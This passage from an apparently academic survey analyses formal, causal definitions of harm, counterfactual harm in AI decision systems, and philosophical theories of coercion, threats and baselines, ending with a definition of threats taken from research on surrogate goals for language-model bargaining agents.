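This differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested \$80 and expects a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds \$10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her \$80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of \$100 into a loss of \$2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade,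 however large the penalty. It either scales the investment up or cancels it, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them.

An assistant that penalises harm relative to leaving the investment alone does make the clever trade, which can't leave Alice worse off, but only if the harm penalty $\lambda$ is at least about 12. With a smaller penalty, it also multiplies the investment by 20 and so doesn't protect her.

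Richens and colleagues also tried the method on a model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to data from randomised trials. With no penalty for harm, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day, and with $\lambda=100$ it fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, reducing the drug's average effect by 2% reduced the expected harm by 90%. In this model, small gains in average effectiveness can come with large increases in harm to some patients.

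### Harm compared with a default utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* uses causal models too, but gives the default a different job. Let $x$ be what happened, $o$ its outcome for the person, $u(o)$ the utility of that outcome and $d$ the default utility. On this definition, $x$ harms the person if two conditions hold:

- **H1.** She ends up below the default: $u(o)<d$.
- **H2.** There is an alternative $x'$ and a better outcome $o'$ such that $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

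The event *strictly* harms her if a further condition holds for the same alternative:

- **H3.** She is no better off than she would have been under $x'$: $u(o)\le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that would really have followed $x'$.

H2 and H3 mention different outcomes of the same alternative because of the definition of causation, which Halpern developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl. To test whether $x$ caused the outcome, one switches $x$ to $x'$ and may hold other variables at their actual values. This is how the definition handles preemption. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If one holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and, if being alive is the default, harmed him.

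The same method can be applied to an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and is on course to hit it within 8 seconds. Its standards allow the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take control, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is hurt, but less badly than if the cars had collided. His utility is 1 for no injury, 0.5 for hitting the fence and 0 for hitting the other car, and the default utility is 1.

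Suppose first that the car can only steer into the fence or do nothing. Bob's utility of 0.5 is below the default, so H1 holds. H2 also holds, because if we remove the swerve while holding fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car, Bob is uninjured, which means the swerve caused his injury. H3 fails, because if the car had really done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and Bob's utility would have been 0, which is lower than 0.5. The car therefore harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

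Bob disagrees. He says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the stationary car and back into his lane. To represent his view, the modeller adds "alert the driver" as an option. If Bob is right about his driving, that option leads to a utility of 1. H3 then holds, because 0.5 is less than 1, so the car strictly harmed him.

The two calculations describe the same crash and differ only in the list of options, which the manufacturer had shortened when it designed the car. It would be strange if a company could avoid causing strict harm by building a car that lacked the safer option. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* doesn't settle the disagreement between Bob and the manufacturer, but offers the model as a way to state exactly what they disagree about.

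The choice of default utility can matter just as much. Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money, although the waiter would have been better off with the tip. The causal structure is the same as when he keeps the golf clubs, and the utilities could be too. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, it is natural to take receiving a tip as the default, so H1 holds and Batman harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip and he does no harm.

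Beckers, Chockler and Halpern regard this flexibility as a feature of the definition and give no general recipe for choosing the default. They justify particular choices with different kinds of reasons. They say that the American waiter almost always receives a tip, which is a prediction, but they set Robin's default at no golf clubs because nothing suggests he is *entitled* to expect any. The equations don't determine which kind of reason should take priority when custom and entitlement support different defaults.

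### The dispute over defaults

The two definitions differ on the case of a patient with a very rare allergy. A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes the usual medicine, and the patient has a reaction far worse than the original illness. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, the obvious default action is the one the guidelines require. Because the doctor took that action, the formula from Richens and colleagues compares it with itself and gives a harm of zero. A default utility avoids this problem because it need not be the utility that any particular action would have produced.

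Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and is not assumed to be harmless or morally right. If we ask whether the medicine harmed the patient, the natural comparison is with giving no medicine, which yields a positive harm. If a doctor neglects a patient whom the guidelines say to treat, the natural comparison is with the required treatment. The default is therefore an input to the formula that depends on the question being asked.

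This answers the objection, but it leaves the choice of comparison to whoever asks the question. Most people understand which comparison a question calls for without thinking about it. A program that manages someone's treatment can't rely on that intuition, so its designer has to choose the default in advance. If the designer chose the treatment recommended in the guidelines, the system would count no harm from any treatment that followed them.

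Default utilities also cause problems. Richens and colleagues imagine that Bob has \$1, Alice steals some amount $K$ from him by hacking his credit card, and Eve feels sorry for him and gives him $K$. If Bob's default is the \$1 he started with, he ends up exactly at the default, so H1 fails and Alice's theft did him no harm under this definition. To count the full theft as harm, the default would have to be at least $1+K$. The amount Bob was entitled to expect would then have to rise with the amount Alice steals, which is hard to justify.

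They also object to the freedom to hold variables fixed. A soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and suppose that the officer had attempted the rescue, the soldier lives, so by H2 the officer's inaction harmed him. H3 doesn't prevent this result, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. The result seems wrong, even though the same method gives the right answer about the heart attack.

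Richens and colleagues deal with preemption by choosing which causal paths to count. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, the modeller can ignore Alice's effect on Eve and count only her direct effect on Bob. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* objects that they don't explain how to choose the paths, so a modeller can choose the ones that give the desired answer.

Richens and colleagues give two examples that make this objection look serious. In the first, Alice steals \$1 of Bob's \$2, which stops Eve from stealing both dollars. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The same equations describe both examples. In each, Alice's harm to Bob is 1 if we count only the direct path and 0 if we count every path.

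Most people want the first answer for the theft and the second for the shooting. Richens and colleagues accept both, explaining that Alice fired *because* of what Eve would otherwise have done. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on Alice's purpose, which the equations don't include.

The two sides also disagree about the two treatments. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the size of a harm as

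$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\},$$

taking whichever alternative makes this largest. They calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, where Richens and colleagues had 0% and 10%. The 16% are patients who die on Treatment 1 but would have lived on Treatment 2: 20% die, and four in five of them have no allergy. The 20% are all the patients whom Treatment 2 kills, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway.

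Beckers and colleagues argue for comparing all three options at once instead of comparing each treatment only with no treatment. Richens and colleagues answer that medicine doesn't usually work this way. If a drug fails a patient whom another drug would have saved, people call it less effective for him, not harmful. Richens and colleagues allow that the stricter measure may suit a doctor who can tell in advance which drug each patient needs. Here the doctor can't tell, so Richens and colleagues' figures seem closer to what most people mean by a harmful drug.

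### Why outcome statistics don't reveal harm

Even a perfect trial of both treatments with millions of patients couldn't reveal that one harms nobody and the other harms a tenth of the patients who take it. Researchers would learn that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive on each treatment, but they would never see how the same patient fares both with and without treatment.

The statistics do put each treatment's harm between 0 and 0.2. Anyone a treatment harms is among both the 20% who die on it and the 50% who would have survived without it, and these groups might not overlap at all, or the first might lie entirely within the second. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in the penalty when nobody knows the true model. This is cautious, but it gives both treatments the same penalty. To tell them apart, one would need to know how they work, for example that Treatment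 2 kills through an allergy unrelated to the disease.

Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Standard training objectives are factual, including those that learn from human ratings. They conclude that a factual objective ranks actions the same way in two environments with identical outcome statistics, even if an action does more harm in one than in the other.

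They prove that, under mild conditions, optimizing any such objective will therefore lead to a needlessly harmful action in some environment, even after retraining there. A system trained on doctors' ratings could learn to avoid Treatment 2 and still fail when who is harmed changes but the survival rates stay the same. The theorem doesn't show how often a deployed system would encounter such an environment.

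*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a "causal harm gap", which measures the harm an AI agent expects from a decision, relative to a baseline decision, under the agent's own internal causal model. This is useful for predicting the agent's choices, but it can differ from the harm people actually suffer, since an agent with a bad model could expect no harm and cause a great deal.

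Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) estimate the harm from systems that restrict people's choices in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Someone classifying an image, perhaps by naming a skin condition, must choose from a short list of answers selected by the system. Short lists can make people more accurate on average, but they can also leave out the right answer when someone would have found it alone, which Straitouri and her co-authors count as harm.

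Straitouri and colleagues look at what people choose alone and ask what they would have chosen with the system, which lets them estimate the harm before exposing anyone to it. Richens and colleagues would make the comparison in the other direction, starting from what a person chose with the system and asking what she would have chosen alone, so somebody would have to use the system before anyone could measure the harm.

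The researchers still need an assumption about choices nobody observes. Under the stronger of the two they consider, a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from any shorter list that contains it. The system then harms her only when it removes a right answer she would have picked, and the researchers can count those cases. The assumption is plausible, but no experiment can verify it, because nobody can make the same choice twice in exactly the same circumstances.

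The weaker assumption is that people do at least as well *on average* with a shorter list that contains the right answer. Experiments can test this assumption, but it gives only a range for the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people working alone get 77 of 100 images right. The system leaves out the right answer for 5 images, including 3 that people would have got right alone. The harm is then at least 3 in 100.

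For the other 95 images the right answer is still on the list, and people working alone get 21 of them wrong. With the list they do no worse on average, so they get at most 21 wrong. Those could all be images they would have got right alone, so the upper limit is $3+21=24$ in 100. A range from 3% to 24% would not help a hospital much, and Straitouri and colleagues say that the gap between their limits is often large.

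They tested the method on noisy photographs of objects in 16 categories. One dataset had 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone, and another had 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using such a system. In the main experiments, which rely on the stronger assumption, every system that shortened the list caused some harm. The settings with the highest average accuracy also exceeded a harm limit of 1%. So a designer may have to accept more mistakes overall to avoid causing people to get answers wrong that they would have got right alone.

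The result is limited to a single set of images, and it treats all wrong answers as equally bad, which would not be true of skin conditions. It also doesn't show what would happen if people could ignore the list, since everyone had to choose from it.

### Ranking options and adding up harms

Someone choosing among several options might want the one that harms the fewest people. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that comparing the options two at a time can produce a circular ranking. They imagine three treatments for latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

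| Option | Outcomes, with rank |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of tuberculosis patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, because without treatment most would have the latent disease instead of a resistant form. A health service that replaced its standard treatment whenever a new one helped at least as many people as it harmed could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak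 antibiotics are worse than no treatment by the same test.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility. With the ranks as utilities, all three options average 3.5, so none is harmful compared with another and the options don't form a circle. But this definition can't distinguish the two treatments that Richens and colleagues began with, since both save 80% of patients. That is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks it matters whether the doctor or the disease killed a patient.

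The circle also depends on two features of the comparison that Sawant and Stensrud criticise. The comparison counts how many patients do worse but not how much worse they do, and its baseline changes whenever the standard treatment changes. The harm-penalised utility measures the size of each loss. If the default action stays the same, it also gives every option a single score, so the options can't form a circle. The circle could return if the default moved with current medical practice, which does change.

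*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the count of harmed people to systems that make a sequence of decisions. At each step, it compares an action with an alternative that does worse on average. The *harm rate* is the share of people who would have done better with the alternative, and the *harm value* is the expected size of their loss. If people differ enough in how they respond, the harm rate can be large even when the action is clearly better on average. A system that chooses actions only by their average results would not take this harm into account.

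Even when the harm to each person is known, we still have to decide how to combine those harms. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. If one policy harms people at random and the other always harms members of the same poor minority, the totals are equal, but few people would judge the policies alike. They also compare a policy that is certain to do one unit of harm to one known person with a policy that gives each of $n$ people a $1/n$ chance of the same harm. The expected total is the same, but people find it especially troubling to place all the risk on a single victim.

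## Coercion as a threat measured from a baseline

A robber who says "your money or your life" usually gets the money without shooting anyone. A pickpocket could have taken the victim's wallet too, but without coercing her. The robber differs in the choice he gave her, and in particular in what would have happened if she had refused. The formulas for harm omit this because they start from what a person actually got.

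### Nozick's six conditions

Nozick's 1969 essay offered necessary and sufficient conditions for one person, P, to coerce another, Q, into not doing some action A (in the robbery, keeping the wallet). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion simplifies them to a list of six.

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A. The robber wants the passer-by not to keep her wallet.
2. P communicates a claim to Q. He speaks to her, or lets her see the gun.
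3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing A. If she keeps the wallet he will shoot, and she would rather lose it than die.
4. Q finds the claim credible. She believes he may well shoot.
5. Q does not do A. She hands the wallet over.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make it less likely that P will bring about the consequence. She hands it over so that he won't shoot.

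The pickpocket fails condition 2 because he communicates nothing. Kiener describes a victim who thinks the robber's gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity for him. Conditions 4 and 6 both fail, so the robber has not coerced the victim. The gun doesn't have to be real, though, because no condition requires P to be able to do what he says. Gorr (1986), in *Toward A Theory of Coercion*, repeats Martin Gunderson's point that one can rob a bank with a fake pistol.

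Nozick's full version has more conditions. *Coercion: Nozick*, a 2026 ethics course handout, explains them through the unusual cases that motivate them. In one, someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" and means to shoot, but the hearer stops because he thinks the shout is about a loose rock overhead. He is being cautious and has not been coerced, so Nozick requires Q to know that P has made a threat. In another, a listener announces that he will turn off his hearing aid if the speaker utters another word. The speaker falls silent because continuing would be pointless, though he would have lost nothing by it. Nozick therefore adds that doing A must leave Q worse off if P does what he said.

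Condition 1 needs changing as well. In the handout's example, a robber has bet that his victim will refuse. He hopes she keeps her money, and he intends to kill her if she does. If she gives in, he has coerced her, although he did not want her to comply. Nozick therefore replaces the condition with a requirement that part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.

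This revised condition also separates threats from warnings. Before a union election, a factory owner announces that he will close the factory if the union wins. If he would rather stay open and has committed himself to closing only to frighten the voters, he is threatening them. If a unionised factory wouldn't be worth running and he simply wants the workers to know that, he is warning them. The hard case is an owner who would close after a union win anyway but announces it to sway the vote. Nozick leans towards calling this a warning, because the owner's strategy explains the announcement but not the closure. According to the handout, critics may find this distinction unstable.

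In every version, the workers can elect the union and lose the factory, or keep the factory and do without the union. Only the owner's reasons differ. Under Nozick's definition, then, whether the owner has threatened anybody depends on those reasons as well as on the workers' options.

### Why a threat needs a baseline

A threat has the basic form "P will bring about a consequence C if and only if Q does A." An ordinary sale has the same form, since the baker will withhold the bread if and only if the customer keeps her money. A robber and a drug company could therefore both say "your money or your life", so we need something outside the proposal to distinguish a threat from an offer.

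The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test adapted from Gorr and the legal theorist Mitchell Berman. Split the proposal into two simple conditionals, one for each thing Q might do. Of the two consequences that P might bring about, take the one Q likes less and compare it with the baseline. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the consequences, $b$ is the baseline and $V$ measures how well Q fares, the proposal is a threat when

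$$\min\{V(c_1),\,V(c_2)\} < V(b),$$

and otherwise it is an offer.

The robber proposes to harm a passer-by if she keeps her valuables and not to harm her if she hands them over. She would rather not be harmed, and passers-by who keep their valuables normally aren't, so the proposal is a threat. A holiday salesman proposes to provide a holiday if the customer pays and not to provide one if she doesn't. She would rather have the holiday than go without, but nobody normally gives her free holidays. Turning the salesman down leaves her where she was, so his proposal is an offer.

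Philosophers call a proposal that combines a threat and an offer a "throffer". Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that he will pay her \$100 if she withdraws a complaint and break her windows if she doesn't. One branch is better than the baseline and the other is worse. The test depends only on the branch she likes less, so the whole proposal counts as a threat, however large the payment. That seems right as a description of the proposal, but it doesn't follow that the landlord has coerced her. If she would have withdrawn the complaint for the \$100 alone and gave no thought to her windows, condition 6 fails.

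The test is only as definite as its baseline. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and each adjective can describe either the predicted baseline or the moral one. The two baselines differ in his best-known example, a slave whose owner beats him every day. The baseline also causes problems when nobody has done anything wrong.

### Subtracting the proposer

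A baker has sold a customer a loaf for \$3 every morning for years, and today he asks for \$4. In the normal course of events, she would have a loaf and be \$3 poorer. If she refuses to pay \$4, she goes without bread, which leaves her worse off than usual. Nozick's baseline therefore implies that the baker has threatened her, which is hard to believe because he has only made a worse offer than yesterday's.

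The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used a case like this to argue for a different comparison. *Coercion: Frankfurt*, another handout from the same course, explains that he asks what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the baker, the customer would have her money and no bread, which is also what she has if she turns him down, so he is not threatening her. Without the robber, the passer-by would have kept her wallet and her life, so he is threatening her.

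Subtraction seems to work less well for one of Nozick's examples, in which a drug dealer usually sells an addict his dose for \$20. One day the dealer demands that the addict also beat somebody up. Nozick calls this a threat to withhold the drug, and Frankfurt agrees. But if we subtract the dealer, the addict has no dose, just as the customer has no bread, so subtraction alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

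Frankfurt separates the dealer from the baker by asking whether the proposer has the other person "in his power". The addict cannot readily get the drug elsewhere, he will deteriorate badly without it, and the dealer demands an improper price. When all three conditions hold, withholding a benefit amounts to a threat. The baker's customer can go to another shop. Frankfurt applies the same idea to a robbery victim who owns magic seven-league boots and can be miles away in a single step. The robber has no power over someone who can leave without losing anything, so his proposal is at most an ineffective threat.

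The addition restores the verdict but introduces a moral term, since somebody has to decide which prices are improper. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, objects that the addition excludes real threats. In an example he takes from Daniel Lyons, a donor who has supported a college for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and his demand is just, so he takes no improper advantage of anyone, but Zimmerman still thinks he is making a coercive threat.

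Zimmerman prefers a version of subtraction in which the baseline is what Q could have done for herself if P had not made his proposal. If the baker's customer can buy a cheaper loaf elsewhere, his new price is merely unattractive, whatever he charged before. This version is useful because the baseline depends on the customer's alternatives rather than the baker's habits, but it leaves open what to say when she has no alternatives.

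The result also depends on how much of P's past conduct we remove when we subtract him. Gorr considers someone who pays \$5,000 in advance for an important service. On the day, the provider refuses to perform it unless she pays another \$5,000. If we remove only the second demand, she gets the service she paid for. If we remove all her dealings with the provider, she still has her first \$5,000. A refusal leaves her with neither the service nor the money, so the provider is threatening her on both readings. The baker had promised nobody a \$3 loaf and had taken nobody's money in advance, so he looks threatening only on the narrower reading, on which he keeps selling at the old price.

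Setting the baseline also requires choosing whether to remove one act or every act of its kind. Nozick discusses the proposal "if you do that, I will punish you". It is plainly a threat if the baseline removes only this punishment, but he remarks that nobody knows what the world would be like without any punishment. For Zimmerman, the choice decides the political question of whether wage offers are coercive. In a perfectly competitive labour market, removing one employer's offer changes nothing for the worker, because another firm pays the same, so the offer cannot coerce him. If all such offers are removed, the comparison is with how he would fare if work were organised differently, and the wage offer might then be coercive.

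Zimmerman thinks the only difficulty with the wider subtraction is that we may not know what the world would then be like, but this practical difficulty seems larger than he allows. The baker's customer can check what a loaf costs next door, whereas setting a baseline without the whole labour market takes a long chain of guesses about what would replace it.

### Offers that might coerce

If P has already ruined Q's alternatives, P can make a proposal that Q welcomes but that still seems coercive. Zimmerman's central example involves two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a man from the mainland, where much better jobs were open to him, and abandons him on the beach. The next day the owner proposes that the man take a job in his factory or starve. The second owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, sees the man's plight, reaches him before the first owner does, and proposes the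 same terms.

Both owners are making offers, Zimmerman concedes, because the man on the beach would rather have a bad job than starve. He thinks that both exploit the man, but that only the kidnapper coerces him. An offer coerces, on his view, when two further conditions hold:

- There is some other feasible situation that Q would strongly prefer to the one in which the proposal finds him.
- P actively prevents Q from being in that situation.

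The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a variant in which the employer keeps people on the island by stopping them from building boats. This also meets the second condition, because P only has to block their departure, whether or not he brought them there.

Feasibility must take some account of cost, or almost anything would be feasible for a sufficiently generous employer. Zimmerman counts the cost to P when P merely fails to help, but not when P is the obstacle, so the kidnapper can't claim that releasing his workers is infeasible because it would be expensive.

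Zimmerman tests the idea on several pairs of cases. If a man throws a non-swimmer into the water and then offers to save her in exchange for her life savings, he coerces her. He also coerces her if he removed the life jacket from her boat before it capsized and then makes the same offer. A stranger who happens to pass and names the same price only exploits her. Zimmerman is inclined to say that a trader coerces a sick man if he quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges him an outrageous price. If an accident instead destroys everyone else's penicillin, and the trader charges the same patient the same price for what is left, the trader only exploits him.

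It is hard to say what counts as preventing. According to a later article, also titled *Coercive Wage Offers*, Lawrence Alexander objected in 1983 that capitalists could give all their capital to their workers. The workers would presumably prefer that, and the capitalists resist it. If resisting counts as preventing, essentially every capitalist wage offer is coercive. Zimmerman can reply that declining to give something away is a failure to help, not an obstacle. But he is himself unsure how to separate the two. He describes workers in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy their steel plant when its owner decided to close it, but nobody would lend them the money. He leaves open whether the people who controlled the capital prevented the purchase or merely declined to help.

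For Zimmerman, motives can also affect whether an offer is coercive. One prosecutor charges a suspect with heroin trafficking because he has a strong case, and only later thinks of offering a lighter charge in exchange for evidence. Another has a weak case and brings the same charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. Both put the suspect in a position where the deal looks attractive, but Zimmerman judges that only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive. He admits he doesn't know whether coercion always requires such an intention or, if it doesn't, why it does in some cases.

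The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg dropped the requirement that P have caused Q's predicament. In his example, which Kiener describes, a woman can't afford life-saving treatment for her child, and a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for it on the condition that she has sex with him. He did not make the child ill or the mother poor. Without him the child would die, so his proposal counts as an offer under the subtraction test, and on Zimmerman's conditions he exploits the woman without coercing her. Feinberg says the millionaire does coerce her, because she must either comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence.

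Feinberg's general analysis fits some of his other cases better than it fits the millionaire. In *Failures of Consent*, Feinberg (1986) requires that a coercer who isn't bluffing has "actively intervened" in the other person's options, so that he can prevent them from both refusing and escaping the bad consequence. A chemical company does this when its waste poisons a neighbourhood and it then offers the frightened homeowners a paltry sum for their houses. Feinberg writes that an opportunist who makes the same low offer but has no connection to the waste presumably does not coerce them, though he sets aside the question of coercive offers. The millionaire resembles the opportunist, because the mother had no way to keep her child alive before he made his offer, and he gave her one on the condition that she sleep with him.

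Calling the millionaire a coercer means giving up the idea that coercion takes options away. It also makes it hard to deny that other very attractive offers coerce. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an extremely tempting offer can coerce as well as a frightening threat if only the pressure a person feels matters. Gorr, by contrast, holds that offers never coerce and that exploitation is not a form of coercion.

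The encyclopedia replies to Zimmerman that the argument may be mostly about words. If the island employer coerces anyone, he does so by whatever means he uses to keep people from leaving. His job offer then takes advantage of the position that coercion created. This view keeps the rule that only threats coerce and explains why the innocent factory owner seems different although he makes the same offer.

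The reply creates a problem for anyone who accepts Nozick's list. Kidnapping a man and leaving him on a beach is not a proposal, so it fails condition 2. If the offer of work doesn't coerce him either, then nobody has coerced him at any point, which can't be right. The reply works better if the employer keeps the islanders in place by threatening to shoot boatbuilders. But in the kidnapping case, the prevention can be coercive only if physical force counts as coercion.

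### Force, and threats that fail

Nozick's list covers threats but not force. Feinberg distinguishes the two with the example of a prisoner whose captors want him to walk down a street. They compel him if they tie a rope to him and drag him, because he makes no choice. They coerce him if they jab him with bayonets whenever he stops, because he could in principle stand still and bleed, so he chooses to walk. Each jab hurts him and carries a tacit threat of another. Gorr similarly thinks that torturing a spy to make him talk characteristically combines physical compulsion with coercion.

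An older tradition treated force as the central case of coercion, and there are good practical reasons to agree. Prisons keep people inside with both walls and penalties for trying to escape, and the people who run them treat these as parts of the same job. Police officers give an order and then handcuff anyone who ignores it. Force is a poor way to make somebody sign a contract, but it often keeps her from leaving more effectively than a threat would. If the question is how one person controls what another does, it seems arbitrary to count threatening to lock someone in but not actually locking her in. Limiting coercion to threats makes more sense if the question is whether Q is responsible for what she did, because someone moved by physical force has not acted.

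A similar split explains the disagreement over whether coercion has to succeed. Condition 5 makes success part of the definition, and most theorists accept this. Suppose a robber makes the same demand of two people. One gives him her purse. The other, in a foul mood, tells him to get lost, and he runs away. On Nozick's account, the robber coerced the first and only tried to coerce the second. Philosophers who reject the success condition find it strange that the victims' moods should change what the robber did. Grant Lamond suggests keeping both ideas by distinguishing coercion, which requires success, from coerciveness, which is a quality of the attempt.

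Which of the two matters depends on why someone is asking. As Kiener points out, questions about consent and blame arise only when the victim has given in, since otherwise there is no coerced consent to invalidate and no coerced act to excuse. The victim's reaction is less important for judging the person who made the threat. If a storage company threatens a million customers with the loss of files they have paid to keep, a regulator would want to know about every message, including those that customers ignored.

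### The definition in bargaining theory

People who study bargaining between strategic agents often use a different contrast. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that, unless the target gives something up, the threatener will do something harmful that she would "otherwise not be interested in". In its example, Alice says that if Bob doesn't leave the local market, she will spend \$100 on advertisements attacking his business. She has no other use for the advertisements, so she would keep her \$100 if they couldn't influence Bob.

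Let $u_P(Y)$ be what carrying out the act $Y$ is worth to the threatener P when it cannot affect anyone's decisions, and $u_P(\text{not }Y)$ what leaving it undone is worth. On this definition P threatens Q with $Y$ if $Y$ would harm Q and

$$u_P(Y) < u_P(\text{not } Y).$$

For Alice, the left side is $-100$ and the right side is 0. Oesterheld and colleagues give the definition in passing, without attributing it to anyone. On coercion by threats more generally, they refer to work from the 1960s by Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, who studied threats as moves in a strategic contest.

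This definition is attractive because it identifies acts that waste resources. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she spends \$100 to make him worse off and gains nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues want to prevent this when an AI agent bargains for Bob. They give the agent a "surrogate goal", so that it tries as hard to avoid Alice burning \$100 as to avoid her spending \$100 to hurt Bob. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses.

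They used 101 scenarios to test whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. Two methods worked much better than simply instructing a model to adopt the goal. One was further training, which they did on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The other was to have a model translate the money-burning threat into an ordinary one and then answer that in a fresh context.

The table applies the bargaining definition to the cases that Nozick and his critics discuss.

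| Case | Nozick | Bargaining definition |
|---|---|---|
| Robber with a gun | Threat | Threat, unless he would like to shoot her anyway |
| Holiday salesman | Offer | No threat |
| Owner who would rather not close the factory | Threat | Threat |
| Owner who would close anyway and says so to sway the vote | Probably a warning | No threat |
| Slave owner who offers to skip the daily beating in return for a task | Threat | No threat |
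| Baker who raises his price | Threat, if the old price is the baseline | Depends on whether refusing to sell is a harm |

The definitions give the same answer about the factory, for similar reasons. Nozick asks whether the owner decided to close partly to make voting for the union worse. Under the bargaining definition, the question is whether he would still close if he could not influence the vote. This second test is often easier to apply. For example, the storage company is not threatening its customer if it would delete her files on Friday to save money even if her account no longer accepted replies.

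They disagree about anyone who is cruel for its own sake. The slave owner beats the slave every day for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour, so he does not do it only to gain compliance. A robber who enjoys shooting people would not shoot only for that reason either. It would be perverse to conclude that a sadist coerces less than a robber who shoots with regret. That conclusion is less strange for someone designing a bargaining agent, because refusing to give in to threats discourages people like Alice, who have nothing to gain except compliance, but not the sadist.

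This definition still needs a baseline to distinguish haggling from extortion. Suppose the baker would rather sell a loaf for \$3 than not sell it, but says he will accept nothing below \$4. He would lose a sale by turning away a customer who offers \$3, and he would do it only to get the higher price, so the inequality is satisfied. Whether he is threatening her then depends on whether turning her away *harms* her. It does compared with selling her the loaf for \$3, but not compared with her never having come into the shop.

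## Whether the baseline must be a moral one

Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to the slave's behavior. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. If the slave refuses, he gets the beating he was going to get anyway. He is no worse off than on the predicted baseline, so the proposal counts as an offer. But the owner ought not to beat him at all, so refusing leaves the slave far worse off than on the moral baseline, and by that comparison the proposal is a threat.

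Hardly anyone thinks the slave is just accepting a good offer. Using the predicted baseline also rewards the owner for his past cruelty, because the same proposal would count as a threat rather than an offer if he had never beaten the slave before.

The moral baseline is ambiguous too. Kiener notes that what ought to happen could be that the owner doesn't beat the slave, or that the man isn't a slave at all. In Nozick's case the choice makes no difference, because a beating is worse than either. But suppose another owner, who never beats anyone, promises a slave a day's rest in return for extra work at harvest. If the slave refuses, he is no worse off than any slave whose owner doesn't beat him, but much worse off than a free man. Whether this owner is threatening him depends on how much of the injustice we remove when we imagine what ought to have happened.

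### Letting the recipient choose

Nozick proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the moral baseline applies and the owner is threatening him.

The same rule can select the predicted baseline. The drug dealer from the last section refuses to sell an addict his usual dose unless the addict also beats somebody up. If nobody ought to sell the drug, the addict has no dose on the moral baseline, and turning the dealer down leaves him no worse off. But the addict prefers the usual course of events, in which he gets his dose, and compared with that, the dealer's proposal is a threat.

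Let $r$ be the recipient's situation if she refuses, $b_p$ the predicted baseline and $b_m$ the moral one. If people prefer whichever baseline leaves them better off, then on Nozick's rule a proposal is a threat when

$$V(r) < \max\{V(b_p),\,V(b_m)\}.$$

A proposal is a threat if it would be one on either baseline. This protects the slave, but it also explains the odd verdict on the baker, since his customer wants to keep the old price even though nobody owes it to her.

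Gorr extended the idea by letting the recipient's preferences decide every case, since he saw no reason for them to matter less when the baselines agree than when they diverge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can want almost anything. A worker who shirks would like to keep his wages, and a customer who ignores her electricity bills would like to keep her power. Firing him and cutting her off are normal, and most people think both are fair, but these outcomes are worse than what the worker and the customer want. Gorr's proposal therefore seems to imply that ordinary commerce is full of coercive threats.

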